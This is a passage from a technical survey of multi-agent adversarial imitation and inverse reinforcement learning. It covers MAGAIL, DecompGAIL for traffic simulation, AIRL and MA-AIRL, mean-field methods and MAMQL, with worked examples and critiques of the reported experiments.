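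If the weights were free, a single violation could make this sum arbitrarily large. Song and colleagues set $\lambda(\tau_i)$ to the probability that $\tau_i$ occurs when player $i$ follows some other policy $\pi_i$ and everyone else keeps to $\pi^*$. The weighted sum of the $Q_i$ is then the average return of a player who follows $\pi_i$ for the length of the sequence and $\pi^*$ afterwards. As the sequences get longer, discounting makes the later part negligible, which gives Theorem 4:

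$$L\;\to\;\sum_i\big[V_i(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})-V_i(\pi^*)\big].$$

The crossing has only one step, so its weights are just action probabilities. If both drivers wait, either would gain 3 by going. If the alternative policies make them go with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the sum is $3p_1+3p_2$. Its maximum is 6, the exploitability of both drivers waiting.

The right-hand side of Theorem 4 is the summed regret in the min-max formulation of Goktas and colleagues. Song and colleagues used it to define multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning as

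$$\max_r\;\Big\{-\psi(r)+\sum_i V_i(\pi_E)-\max_\pi\sum_i\big[V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{E,-i})+\beta H_i(\pi_i)\big]\Big\},$$

where $\pi_E$ is the experts' profile, $\psi$ penalises some rewards more than others, and $\beta$ sets the size of the entropy bonus. Without the penalty and the bonus, this is the problem in Corollary 1 of Goktas and colleagues with the sign reversed. Song and colleagues had therefore posed that problem seven years earlier. Goktas and colleagues added the proof that its solutions are exactly the inverse Nash equilibria, and an algorithm with a bound on its running time. They classify the earlier method as one for quantal response equilibria, which fits the version with the entropy bonus, since that version expects experts to make some mistakes.

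Theorem 3, a step toward Theorem 4, fails when the game involves chance. According to the theorem, $Q_i(\tau_i)$ never exceeds the starting value at an equilibrium, for any sequence. Suppose a player has only one available action, and a coin toss then leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. Ignoring discounting, the starting value is 5. The player cannot deviate, so its policy is optimal, yet the sequence with the lucky toss is worth 10. Theorem 4 still holds because weighting the sequences by their probabilities averages out the luck.

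### Where the algorithm departs from the theory

Theorem 6 is the multi-agent counterpart of Ho and Ermon's result. It describes the policies that come out of inverse reinforcement learning followed by a search for an equilibrium under the inferred rewards. Each player's policy minimises

$$-\beta H_i(\pi_i)+\psi_i^*\big(\rho_{\pi_i,\pi_{E,-i}}-\rho_{\pi_E}\big),$$

where $\psi_i^*$ measures the difference between two occupancy measures. One comes from the experts playing together. The other comes from player $i$ using its new policy while the experts play all the other roles.

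The theorem assumes that the inferred rewards have a unique equilibrium. For a single agent, the entropy bonus guarantees a unique solution. Song and colleagues likewise choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, but at the crossing, each driver goes with probability 3/14 in that equilibrium. If the first driver always went and the second always waited in the recordings, even the correct payoffs would lead to the wrong behaviour.

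Like Algorithm 2, the formula also requires the experts' policies, because the learner has to practise with the experts. Song and colleagues have only recordings of the experts, so they let the learned policies play together and compare the resulting occupancy measure, $\rho_\pi$, with the experts'. They justify this with Proposition 7, which shows that with GAIL's penalty and no entropy bonus, both versions have the same minimum, at the experts' policies.

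That equivalence holds only at the minimum. Before training reaches it, each agent is learning to behave like an expert among partners who do not yet behave like experts. The substitution also removes the regret from the problem. With experts as the other players, $V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{E,-i})-V_i(\pi_E)$ is what player $i$ would gain by deviating, but with learners it becomes $V_i(\pi)-V_i(\pi_E)$, which only compares the learners' returns with the experts'. The practical algorithm includes no test of whether a player could do better by deviating, and Bergerault and colleagues count it among the methods whose policies remain exploitable.

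Dropping the equilibrium test can help MAGAIL reach the equilibrium in the recorded data. Algorithm 3 could get stuck with both drivers doing the opposite of what they did in the record, because those policies were also an equilibrium. In MAGAIL, the first driver's discriminator would give a higher reward to whichever action the first expert took, regardless of the payoffs. As long as each driver occasionally tries the other action, both would move towards the recorded behaviour.

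### Training and its three variants

MAGAIL's objective adds up one GAIL objective per agent:

$$\min_\pi\max_{D_1,\dots,D_n}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_i\log D_i(s,a_i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_i\log\big(1-D_i(s,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Training follows GAIL's loop, except that all the current policies act together in the environment. Each $D_i$ learns to separate learner $i$'s state-action pairs from expert $i$'s, and $\log D_i(s,a_i)$ is the cost for agent $i$'s policy. Each agent also has a baseline network that predicts the agent's return.

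The baseline reduces noise in the policy gradient by estimating the result an agent can expect, since a gradient step should reinforce an action only if its result was better than that. Because an agent's result also depends on what the others do, Song and colleagues give the baseline the other agents' actions as an input. Each policy uses only its own agent's observations, so the agents can act separately after training.

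The objective above describes the decentralised variant, which assumes nothing about how the agents' rewards are related. The discriminators are separate, but they still depend on one another because each agent's behaviour changes the states that the others encounter.

A discriminator that receives only one agent's action can fail to detect poor coordination. At the crossing with the unrecorded traffic light, two learned drivers who each go at random half the time often collide, yet both discriminators output 1/2 for every action, as they would for a perfect imitation. In a longer game, a crash would change the later states, which might allow the discriminators to detect the problem. *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games* (2025) attributes earlier multi-agent methods' difficulty with correlated behaviour to their independent discriminators.

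The centralised variant is for fully cooperative agents. It uses one discriminator for the joint behaviour and gives every agent the same reward, so it would detect the collisions at the crossing. But two policies that cannot observe the light could not reproduce the recordings exactly.

The zero-sum variant is for two agents with opposite rewards. If the experts are at an equilibrium, the first expert does at least as well against a learner as against the second expert, and a learner that replaces the first expert does no better against the second expert than the first expert did. The discriminator is therefore trained to give the first player high rewards when an expert in that role faces a learner, and low rewards when a learner in that role faces an expert. Since the experts cannot play new games, the method pairs recorded expert trajectories with learned ones. But a recorded expert does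 not react to its new opponent, so the inequalities need not hold for these pairs.

### Experiments with simulated agents

Song and colleagues first tested MAGAIL in particle environments, simple simulations of agents moving in a plane. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker who knows the goal but can't move has to direct a listener who can move but doesn't know the goal. The experts chose their actions by formula. The demonstrations were 100 to 400 episodes of 50 steps, each with new starting positions.

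The comparison methods were behavioural cloning and a version of GAIL that trains each agent separately, with cloned policies as its partners. MAGAIL also started from cloned policies, to reduce the amount of exploration it needed. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better:

| Method | Navigation, 200 episodes | Navigation, 400 episodes | Communication, 200 episodes | Communication, 400 episodes |
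|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | −43.1 | −25.8 | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| Separate GAIL | −39.2 | −18.8 | −11.1 | −9.4 |
| Decentralised MAGAIL | −25.6 | −15.6 | −8.1 | −7.3 |
| Centralised MAGAIL | −23.1 | −15.3 | −7.1 | −7.1 |
| Expert | −13.5 | −13.5 | −6.2 | −6.2 |

On both tasks, centralised MAGAIL did better with 200 demonstrations than cloning did with 400. Training the agents together also helped, since both MAGAIL variants beat separate GAIL. The gap between the two variants is too small to show which is better. In navigation with 200 demonstrations, the gap is 2.5, and the spread over 100 test episodes implies a standard error of about 1.7. The corresponding gap between centralised MAGAIL and cloning is 20.

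Two of the tasks were competitive. In predator-prey, three slower predators chase a faster prey. In keep-away, an agent tries to reach one of two landmarks while an adversary, who doesn't know which one is the target, tries to stop it. The experts were trained by reinforcement learning on the true rewards, and each method had 100 demonstrations. Song and colleagues then used each method to train one side and matched it against an opposing side trained by cloning. The next table gives the reward of the prey or the keep-away agent, so lower numbers are better for the predators and the adversary.

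| Method | As prey | As predators | As keep-away agent | As adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | −93.2 | −93.2 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Separate GAIL | −90.6 | −93.7 | 26.2 | 24.0 |
| Centralised MAGAIL | −91.4 | −93.8 | 26.6 | 23.3 |
| Decentralised MAGAIL | −85.0 | −95.2 | 28.7 | 23.6 |
| Zero-sum MAGAIL | −89.4 | −95.5 | 27.8 | 23.2 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the choice of variant matters, because the decentralised and zero-sum versions often did best. The evidence for this is weak. Rewards varied so much between episodes that even the largest improvement over cloning in predator-prey, 8.2, has a standard error of about 7.6. In keep-away, the largest is 4.5, with a standard error of 2.8. All twelve comparisons between a MAGAIL variant and cloning favour MAGAIL, but they rely on just two cloning results. A cloned opponent is also a lenient test, because it is not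 trained to exploit the weaknesses of the policy it faces.

In the last experiment, two-legged walkers carried a long plank together. The experts demonstrated on flat ground with heavy weights, but the learners faced bumps and lighter weights, so copying the experts' movements would often use too much force. With ten demonstrations, walkers trained by behavioural cloning failed 39.8% of the time and earned an average reward of 1.26, while centralised MAGAIL walkers failed 26.2% of the time and earned 26.57. Most failures came from the plank falling or bouncing off.

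MAGAIL had an advantage here that has little to do with having several agents. Cloning learned only from the recordings, while MAGAIL also trained on the bumpy ground, so it could learn which forces kept the walkers' behaviour close to the demonstrations there. The result supports using a simulator for imitation, provided that the simulator matches the conditions in which the agents will work.

### Why a finished discriminator contains no reward

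The printed algorithm lists the discriminators among its outputs, as reward functions. But once the learners match the experts, the best possible discriminator outputs 1/2 for every state and action, so the cost, $\log D_i$, is about −0.69 everywhere. In a game of fixed length, all policies receive the same total under a constant reward, so a new agent would learn nothing from it. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) acknowledges this problem with GAIL's discriminators and uses a different form of discriminator to recover rewards.

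Stopping early does not solve the problem, because an unfinished discriminator compares the experts with the current learner. Suppose an expert driver goes half the time and the learner goes a quarter of the time. The best discriminator outputs 1/3 for going and 0.6 for waiting, so the costs are −1.10 and −0.51. These correctly push the learner towards going more often, but a new driver trained on them as fixed costs would always go, unlike the expert. This doesn't matter during training, because the costs change as the learner does.

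A discriminator's accuracy can also be close to chance when the imitation is bad. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game in which players hit a ball with a peg, reports a GAIL run with a discriminator loss of about 0.68 and an accuracy of 55–60%, close to the 0.69 and 50% expected from guessing. Yet the learned policy played poorly. The training procedure sometimes froze the discriminator to keep training stable, which may have prevented it from learning more of the differences. The discriminator had still learned to rate play as steadily more expert-like as the peg got closer to the ball. The expert's own reward included a term for that distance, so the discriminator had found a relevant feature even though it did not work well as a reward.

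### Imitating recorded traffic

The main use of multi-agent adversarial imitation on real data has been traffic simulation. Developers of self-driving cars want to test their cars among simulated drivers who behave like people. GAIL models trained to drive one car among recorded vehicles did badly when they controlled all the cars, because they faced situations that had not come up in training. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, trained many cars together with a single shared policy, starting with few cars and adding more. Their method, PS-GAIL, also uses one shared discriminator, which scores each car separately. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes PS-GAIL as a special case of the algorithms of Song and colleagues.

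Sharing lets each car learn from the experience of all the others. Cars can still behave differently because they observe different surroundings, but the method assumes that any two drivers in the same situation would act alike.

PS-GAIL's cars still left the road, collided and braked hard too often. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior Using Multi-Agent Reward Augmented Imitation* (2019) reduced these problems in policies trained on NGSIM, a set of highway recordings, by adding hand-written rewards to the discriminator's reward. The simulated cars drive more safely, but their behavior partly reflects the designers' idea of good driving.

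Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DecompGAIL*, trace much of the instability to the discriminator's inputs. Suppose a simulated car drives well while two nearby cars, controlled by the same unfinished policy, crash into each other. Recordings rarely contain such a crash, so the discriminator gives the whole scene a low score, and the first car gets a low reward for a crash it had no part in. The problem grows quickly with the number of neighbours. When a car has 10 neighbours, 10 pairs of cars include it and 45 do not. When it has 40 neighbours, 40 pairs include it and 780 do not.

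DecompGAIL keeps these irrelevant pairs out of the discriminator. One part of the discriminator looks at a car's path and the map and gives a score $S_i$. Another looks at the paths of the car and one neighbour at a time and gives a score $I_{ij}$. High scores here mean expert-like behaviour, and the car's reward is

$$r_i=-\log(1-S_i)-\sum_j w_{ij}\log(1-I_{ij}),\qquad w_{ij}=\alpha\,e^{-d_{ij}/\beta},$$

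where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two vehicles. With the best settings, $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=2.5$, a neighbour at distance 5 has a weight of 1.35 and one at distance 10 only 0.18. Each car also receives a share of its neighbours' rewards, again weighted by distance, so that it does not become more realistic at their expense.

Guo and colleagues used adversarial training to refine SMART, an existing traffic model trained by behavioural cloning. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has 487,000 training scenes, each with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The models take one second of movement as input and simulate the next eight.

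They compared the stability of their method, DecompGAIL, with that of PS-GAIL, whose discriminator took in 5, 10 or all neighbours within 60 metres. With more neighbours, PS-GAIL's discriminator scores became lower and more variable, and its simulations got worse. DecompGAIL used all the neighbours, and its discriminator scores stayed near 0.5 while its simulations improved.

DecompGAIL came first on Waymo's 2025 leaderboard with a realism score of 0.7864, which combines measures of speed, collisions and road-keeping. The original small SMART model scored 0.7814. The top four entries are within 0.0012 of each other, so their order means little. DecompGAIL was slightly worse than SMART at predicting exact paths. The closest of its simulations was off by 1.42 metres on average, compared with 1.39 for SMART. Guo and colleagues attribute this to training that matches the overall distribution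 of behaviour instead of individual paths.

Their tests of partial versions, on 880 validation scenes, are more informative than the ranking:

| Version | Realism | Collision score |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 0.7836 | 0.9667 |
| No map score | 0.7801 | 0.9794 |
| No neighbour scores | 0.7772 | 0.9573 |
| Neighbours weighted equally | 0.7819 | 0.9635 |
| No share of neighbours' rewards | 0.7871 | 0.9788 |
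| Full DecompGAIL | 0.7889 | 0.9837 |

The collision score measures how well the simulated collision rate matches the real one, and full training closes about half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. But three of the partial versions end up less realistic overall than the model they started from. Adversarial training can therefore make a good cloned policy worse if the discriminator relies on the wrong information. Giving distant neighbours the same weight as close ones was enough to cause this.

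Researchers have also applied adversarial methods to other road users. *Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses* infers the rewards behind evasive manoeuvres from conflicts recorded in Shanghai, using a multi-agent method designed to recover both rewards and policies.

Agents can be realistic on average but still lack variety. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes how adversarially trained agents can all converge on similar behaviour. The Symphony method counteracts this by giving each agent its own longer-term goals and using a discriminator to choose among several possible continuations of the scene.

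The survey describes counterfactual validity as the most fundamental concern, which is whether simulated drivers would respond realistically to events missing from the recordings. A self-driving car under test may well cause such events, for instance by braking where no human would. The leaderboard compares simulated traffic with what happened next in the recordings, so a high score is only indirect evidence of how the simulated drivers would respond to such events.

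## Reading rewards out of the discriminators

A finished GAIL discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere because it compares the expert with a learner that now behaves identically. But the training program can compute the probability of any action under the learner's policy. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) suggested building that probability into the discriminator's formula, so that the learned part describes only the expert. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) turned the idea into a practical method, AIRL, which Yu and colleagues extended to games as MA-AIRL.

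### A discriminator with the policy built in

AIRL's discriminator has the form

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+q(a\mid s)},$$

where $q$ is the learner's current policy and $f$ is a neural network. A high output means expert-like behaviour, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's labelling. The best possible discriminator is still the expert's share of the visits, $\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_q)$. Setting the two expressions equal gives

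$$e^{f(s,a)}=q(a\mid s)\,\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_q(s,a)}.$$

Each occupancy measure is the frequency of a state times the probability of the action there. The learner's action probability therefore cancels, leaving

$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+\log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_q(s)}.$$

The last term disappears once the learner visits each state as often as the expert does. At that point $D$ is 1/2 everywhere, but $f$ still contains the logarithm of the expert's policy.

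In the previous section's example, the expert driver goes half the time and the learner goes a quarter of the time. The best discriminator outputs 2/3 for going and 0.4 for waiting. Solving for $f$ gives $e^f=0.5$ for both actions, which is the expert's policy and doesn't depend on the learner's. A new driver trained on $f$ with an entropy bonus would go half the time, whereas one trained on GAIL's costs from before training finished would always go.

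The learner's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f-\log q$. The average of $-\log q$ is the policy's entropy, so the learner is doing maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with $f$ as its reward.

Finn and colleagues defined their discriminator over whole trajectories and proved that training it is equivalent to a sampling-based form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues found that version too noisy to use. On a simulated four-legged "ant", the whole-trajectory version scored 460.6, compared with 1,238.6 for Fu and colleagues' step-by-step version and 1,537.9 for the expert.

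### Separating the reward from the potential

The logarithm of the expert's policy is not yet the expert's reward. In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the long-run value of taking the action, and the value of a state is $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. It follows that $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is called the advantage of the action. (Economists use the same model for sequences of choices, but attribute the randomness to unobserved influences on each choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that recorded behaviour cannot distinguish the two explanations.)

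An advantage depends on where actions led in the training environment. If turning left at a junction used to lead to the driver's destination, turning left has a high advantage. A new driver trained on that advantage as a reward would still turn left after roadworks closed the road.

The ambiguity behind this is called reward shaping. Choose any function of the state, $\Phi(s)$, as a "potential", and change the reward to

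$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the player cannot influence. Every shaped reward therefore has the same optimal policies, and demonstrations from one environment are not enough to tell these rewards apart. When the outcomes of actions are deterministic, the advantage is the true reward shaped with $V$ as the potential.

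Fu and colleagues build this structure into the network:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma\,h(s')-h(s).$$

At the optimum, $f$ must equal the advantage, $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. Only $h$ can supply the part that depends on the next state, so $h$ must equal $V$ up to a constant. $g$ must then equal the true reward, also up to a constant.

The argument requires that transitions are deterministic and that the true reward depends only on the state. It also requires that chains of shared predecessors link all the states. This last condition fails in a game whose states strictly alternate between two groups, where $g$ could equal the true reward plus a different constant for each group.

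If $g$ can also depend on the action, the separation is no longer guaranteed. The action determines the next state, so $g$ can contain the entire advantage while $h$ stays at zero. Fu and colleagues tried both versions in small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only $g$ recovered the true reward, while the version with actions recovered a shaped advantage. When the transitions changed, a policy trained on that advantage did little better than a random policy.

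They also disabled and shrank the ant's two front legs after the method had learned a reward from an intact ant. Training on the state-only reward produced a crawling gait that scored 130.3. A policy that GAIL had copied from the intact ant scored −58.8, and training on the true reward scored 315.5. But leaving actions out of the reward can make imitation worse. On a simulated running cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, while the version with actions scored 1,840, about the same as the expert.

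### An equilibrium made of noisy replies

To use this approach in a game, Yu and colleagues needed a formula for the probability of a joint action under candidate rewards. The definition of Nash equilibrium does not provide one. It only gives a condition that a profile must meet to be an equilibrium, which several profiles may satisfy, and it assumes that players never make mistakes.

They defined a new concept, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE), as the result of players taking turns to revise their actions. In a one-step game, the player whose turn it is observes the others' current actions and picks its own with probability

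$$P(a_i\mid a_{-i})=\frac{e^{\lambda r_i(a_i,a_{-i})}}{\sum_{a_i'}e^{\lambda r_i(a_i',a_{-i})}}.$$

The choice is random at $\lambda=0$ and approaches the best reply as $\lambda$ grows. Over many turns, the frequencies of the joint actions converge to a single distribution, which is the equilibrium. In a longer game, the construction works backwards from the last step and adds each player's expected future value, including an entropy bonus, to its immediate reward.

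Take the crossing, with $\lambda=1$. If the second driver is waiting, the first gets 3 for going and 0 for waiting, so it goes with probability $e^3/(e^3+1)$, or 0.953. If the second driver is going, the payoffs are −10 and 1, and the first driver goes about once in 60,000 revisions. The long-run probabilities are:

| | Second driver goes | Second driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| First driver goes | 0.00001 | 0.488 |
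| First driver waits | 0.488 | 0.024 |

The drivers coordinate almost as well as if they had a traffic light, because each one reacts to what the other is currently doing. Real drivers who choose at the same moment without a signal could not coordinate this well. The solution concept gives a single answer in a game with three Nash equilibria, but that answer does not describe a crossing where the first driver always goes.

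### Pseudolikelihood

Given an equilibrium distribution, the natural way to infer rewards is to choose those that make the recorded joint actions most likely. The crossing's long-run distribution has a simple formula, but most games have no such formula. A learner would have to compute the distribution over all joint actions for every state and every candidate reward. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions.

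Yu and colleagues replace the joint likelihood with a pseudolikelihood, the product of each agent's probability of replying as it did to the others' recorded actions:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid a_{-i},s).$$

Each factor requires a sum over one agent's own actions, so ten agents with five actions each need only 50 terms. The product is an inaccurate estimate of the joint probability, giving 0.953 for "first goes, second waits" when the true figure is 0.488, but estimating rewards only requires the maximum to be in the right place. The gradient of the log-pseudolikelihood compares each agent's recorded replies with the replies the model predicts, and it is zero when they agree on average.

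Theorem 2 of Yu and colleagues assumes that the demonstrations are independent samples from a unique LSBRE and that the reply probabilities vary smoothly with the reward parameters. Under these assumptions, as the number of demonstrations grows, some point where the gradient of the log-pseudolikelihood is zero approaches a maximum of the joint likelihood. If rewards are linear in the parameters, the log-pseudolikelihood is concave, so every point where its gradient is zero is a maximum. With neural networks, the gradient may also be zero at other points, and training may end at one of them.

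The proof also assumes, though the theorem does not state it, that each agent's replies in the long-run distribution are identical to the reply rule that generated them. This is true at the crossing and in games where all players share one reward, but it can fail when players compete.

In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise, and the second has the opposite payoffs. At $\lambda=1$, whoever revises gets the outcome they want 88% of the time. If a randomly chosen player revises at each turn, the coins match half the time in the long run. Neither player's coin then predicts the other's, so the pseudolikelihood is highest for rewards under which neither player cares about the result. If the players alternate and an observer records the coins after each of the second player's turns, the coins match only 12%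 of the time. The first player's inferred reward then favors a mismatch.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reply rules can be incompatible in this way. They cite work on related models in which the inconsistency becomes small when the rules come from a large dataset, but more data would not help in matching pennies.

### Training MA-AIRL

Theorem 1 links the reply rule to AIRL. When the others' behaviour is fixed, an agent's LSBRE replies solve a maximum-entropy problem for that agent alone. Yu and colleagues therefore give each agent a discriminator,

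$$D_i(s,a)=\frac{e^{f_i(s,a)}}{e^{f_i(s,a)}+q_i(a_i\mid s)},$$

and train all the discriminators to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_i\log D_i(s,a)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_i\log\big(1-D_i(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

while the policies maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_i f_i(s,a)-\log q_i(a_i\mid s)\Big].$$

Each round of training has three steps:

1. All the current policies play together and produce trajectories.
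2. Each discriminator takes a gradient step to separate those trajectories from the experts'.
3. Each policy takes a reinforcement learning step, using either $\log D_i-\log(1-D_i)$ or the reward part of $f_i$ alone.

In the theory's equilibrium, the LSBRE, each agent replies to the others' current actions, but the algorithm learns a policy $q_i(a_i\mid s)$ that takes only the state as input. If the experts also choose independently and the learners match them exactly, every $D_i$ is 1/2 and $f_i$ equals $\log q_i(a_i\mid s)$, which does not depend on what the other agents do. For two drivers playing the crossing's mixed equilibrium, $f_i$ would be −1.54 for going and −0.24 for waiting, whatever the other driver did, so it would not include the penalty of 10 for a collision.

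The shaping term is also weaker here than in the single-agent theorem. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2011 that shaping does not change a game's Nash equilibria, so the same ambiguity exists. Yu and colleagues split $f_i$ into a reward $g_i$ and a potential $h_i$, as AIRL does, but their $g_i$ takes actions as inputs. This version recovered a shaped advantage in the tests of Fu and colleagues, so the split can separate the reward from the shaping but does not guarantee it.

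### Returns and correlations

Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with MAGAIL in the particle environments, using 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. Both methods started from cloned policies, and neither had information about which agents were cooperating.

In cooperative navigation, the experts' average return was −43.2. MA-AIRL reached −47.5 and MAGAIL −52.8, so MA-AIRL's shortfall was less than half as large. In cooperative communication, both methods were within 0.1 of the experts. In keep-away, the agent trained by MA-AIRL did about as well against an expert adversary as an expert agent would. The adversary trained by MA-AIRL played better than the expert adversary, holding an expert agent to −7.37 instead of −6.80, but that does not make it a closer imitation.

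They also measured how well the learned rewards correlate with the true ones. The results for keep-away are:

| Method | Pearson, agent | Pearson, adversary | Pearson, average | Spearman, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGAIL | 0.497 | 0.392 | 0.445 | 0.538 |
| MA-AIRL | 0.720 | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.721 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their rankings. Squaring the average Pearson correlations suggests that a linear function of MA-AIRL's reward would explain about 48% of the variation in the true reward, compared with 20% for MAGAIL's. In navigation, MA-AIRL's correlation stayed high, while MAGAIL's started high but fell sharply during training, as expected when a discriminator's output approaches 1/2.

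Correlation ignores differences in scale and additive constants, which is reasonable because these usually don't change what an agent should do. But a high correlation does not guarantee good behaviour. If expert drivers never crash, a reward with no penalty for crashing can correlate perfectly with the true reward on their trajectories, yet a driver trained on it may crash often.

A good reward can also have a low correlation with the true reward. For a perfectly rational player in an environment without chance, the advantage is a valid reward that leads to optimal play, but it is zero at every step of that play, so it has no correlation with the true reward there.

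*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces EPIC, a distance between reward functions that accounts for shaping. EPIC converts both rewards to a standard form that shaping cannot change, computes their Pearson correlation $\rho$, and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Two rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor have a distance of zero. However, the conversion averages over states and actions drawn independently of each other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where they are inaccurate.

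A more direct test would be to change the game, train new agents on the learned rewards and measure how they play, as Fu and colleagues did with the ant. The MA-AIRL experiments do not include such a test.

### Large populations

MA-AIRL trains a policy and a discriminator for every agent, which is impractical with thousands of agents. Mean-field games simplify this by assuming that agents are interchangeable and that each responds only to the "mean field", the share of the population in each state. At an equilibrium, the policy is a best response to the mean field, and a population following the policy reproduces that mean field. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) notes that such a policy is also an approximate Nash equilibrium in a stationary game with many agents.

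*Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds an entropy bonus to each agent's reward, so that the experts can make mistakes. Every change to the candidate rewards would change the mean field, for which there is no formula. The paper's method, MF-AIRL, therefore estimates the mean field once, by counting how many recorded agents are in each state at each time, and then holds it fixed. This reduces the problem to AIRL for a single agent, and the computation required does not grow with the population. Chen and colleagues prove that the effect of using this estimate vanishes as the number of demonstrations grows, provided that the demonstrations come from a unique equilibrium.

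They did test the learned rewards under changed transition rules, in five simulated games. In each game, they computed the new equilibrium population from the true reward, then trained one agent on the learned reward to respond to that population. In a game about investing in product quality, the agent's policy differed from the correct one by 0.24 (a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero for identical policies), compared with 0.78 and 1.06 for two earlier mean-field methods. In a game about virus infection, the three methods were much closer, at 1.48 compared with 1.55 and 1.76. This test is easier than full transfer because the rest of the population already behaves correctly.

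MF-AIRL's advantage depends on the experts making mistakes. In all five games, an earlier method designed for exact equilibria came slightly closer when Chen and colleagues used fully rational experts, but MF-AIRL came closer with an entropy weight of only 0.1.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the maximum-entropy approach for these games to agents that maximise their long-run average reward instead of a discounted total.

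### MAMQL: one optimisation instead of two

Alternating between training discriminators and training policies is often slow and unstable. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) avoids this alternation with a method called MAMQL. For each agent, MAMQL learns a marginal Q-function, $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$, which is the long-run value of the agent's own action averaged over the other agents' likely actions. The agent's policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\bar Q_i}$, so there is no separate policy to train.

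The Q-function also implies a reward. With $V_i(s)=\log\sum_{a_i}e^{\bar Q_i(s,a_i)}$, the implied reward is the value of an action minus the discounted value of what comes next:

$$\bar R_i(s,a_i)=\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')].$$

Training minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s_0)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\phi(\bar R_i(s,a_i))\big],\qquad \phi(x)=x-\tfrac{x^2}{4}.$$

The second term raises the implied reward of the experts' actions, and the first keeps the method from raising every value. The function $\phi$ peaks at 2, which stops the rewards from growing without limit. Haynam and colleagues adapted this objective from IQ-Learn, a single-agent method.

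Because $\bar R_i$ is an average over the other agents' actions, MAMQL has to fit the full reward function afterwards, and many functions have the same averages. If the second driver at the crossing goes half the time, the first driver's average payoff is −3.5 for going and 0.5 for waiting. A payoff table in which going always has a payoff of −3.5 fits these averages as well as the true one does, but it wrongly makes waiting the better choice when the second driver waits.

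Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three simulated environments. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour alone or more valuable purple gems together. In Overcooked they make soup, and in the third environment four cars cross an intersection. Average returns were:

| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | about 4.5 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
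| IQ-Learn with joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |

MAMQL converged after 4,000 to 13,000 episodes, while MA-AIRL is listed at 100,000 in all three environments, which looks like a limit on training. MA-AIRL's scores may therefore understate what it can do. It also did worse than cloning in two environments. Yu and colleagues start MA-AIRL from cloned policies, but it is not clear whether it started that way in this comparison.

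Haynam and colleagues also report that the mean squared error between MAMQL's rewards and the true ones was 3 to 300 times lower than the baselines'. Unlike correlation, mean squared error counts a constant offset from the true reward as error, and AIRL leaves that constant undetermined even in the best case. MAMQL works only with discrete actions, and its best-performing version still needs a simulator to interact with.

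### MA-UITD: rewards from a fixed record

Researchers who study animals usually have neither a simulator nor a list of discrete actions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, designed a method for a fixed set of recordings. Its rewards depend on the state that an action leads to:

$$r_i(s')=\Phi(s')\cdot w_i.$$

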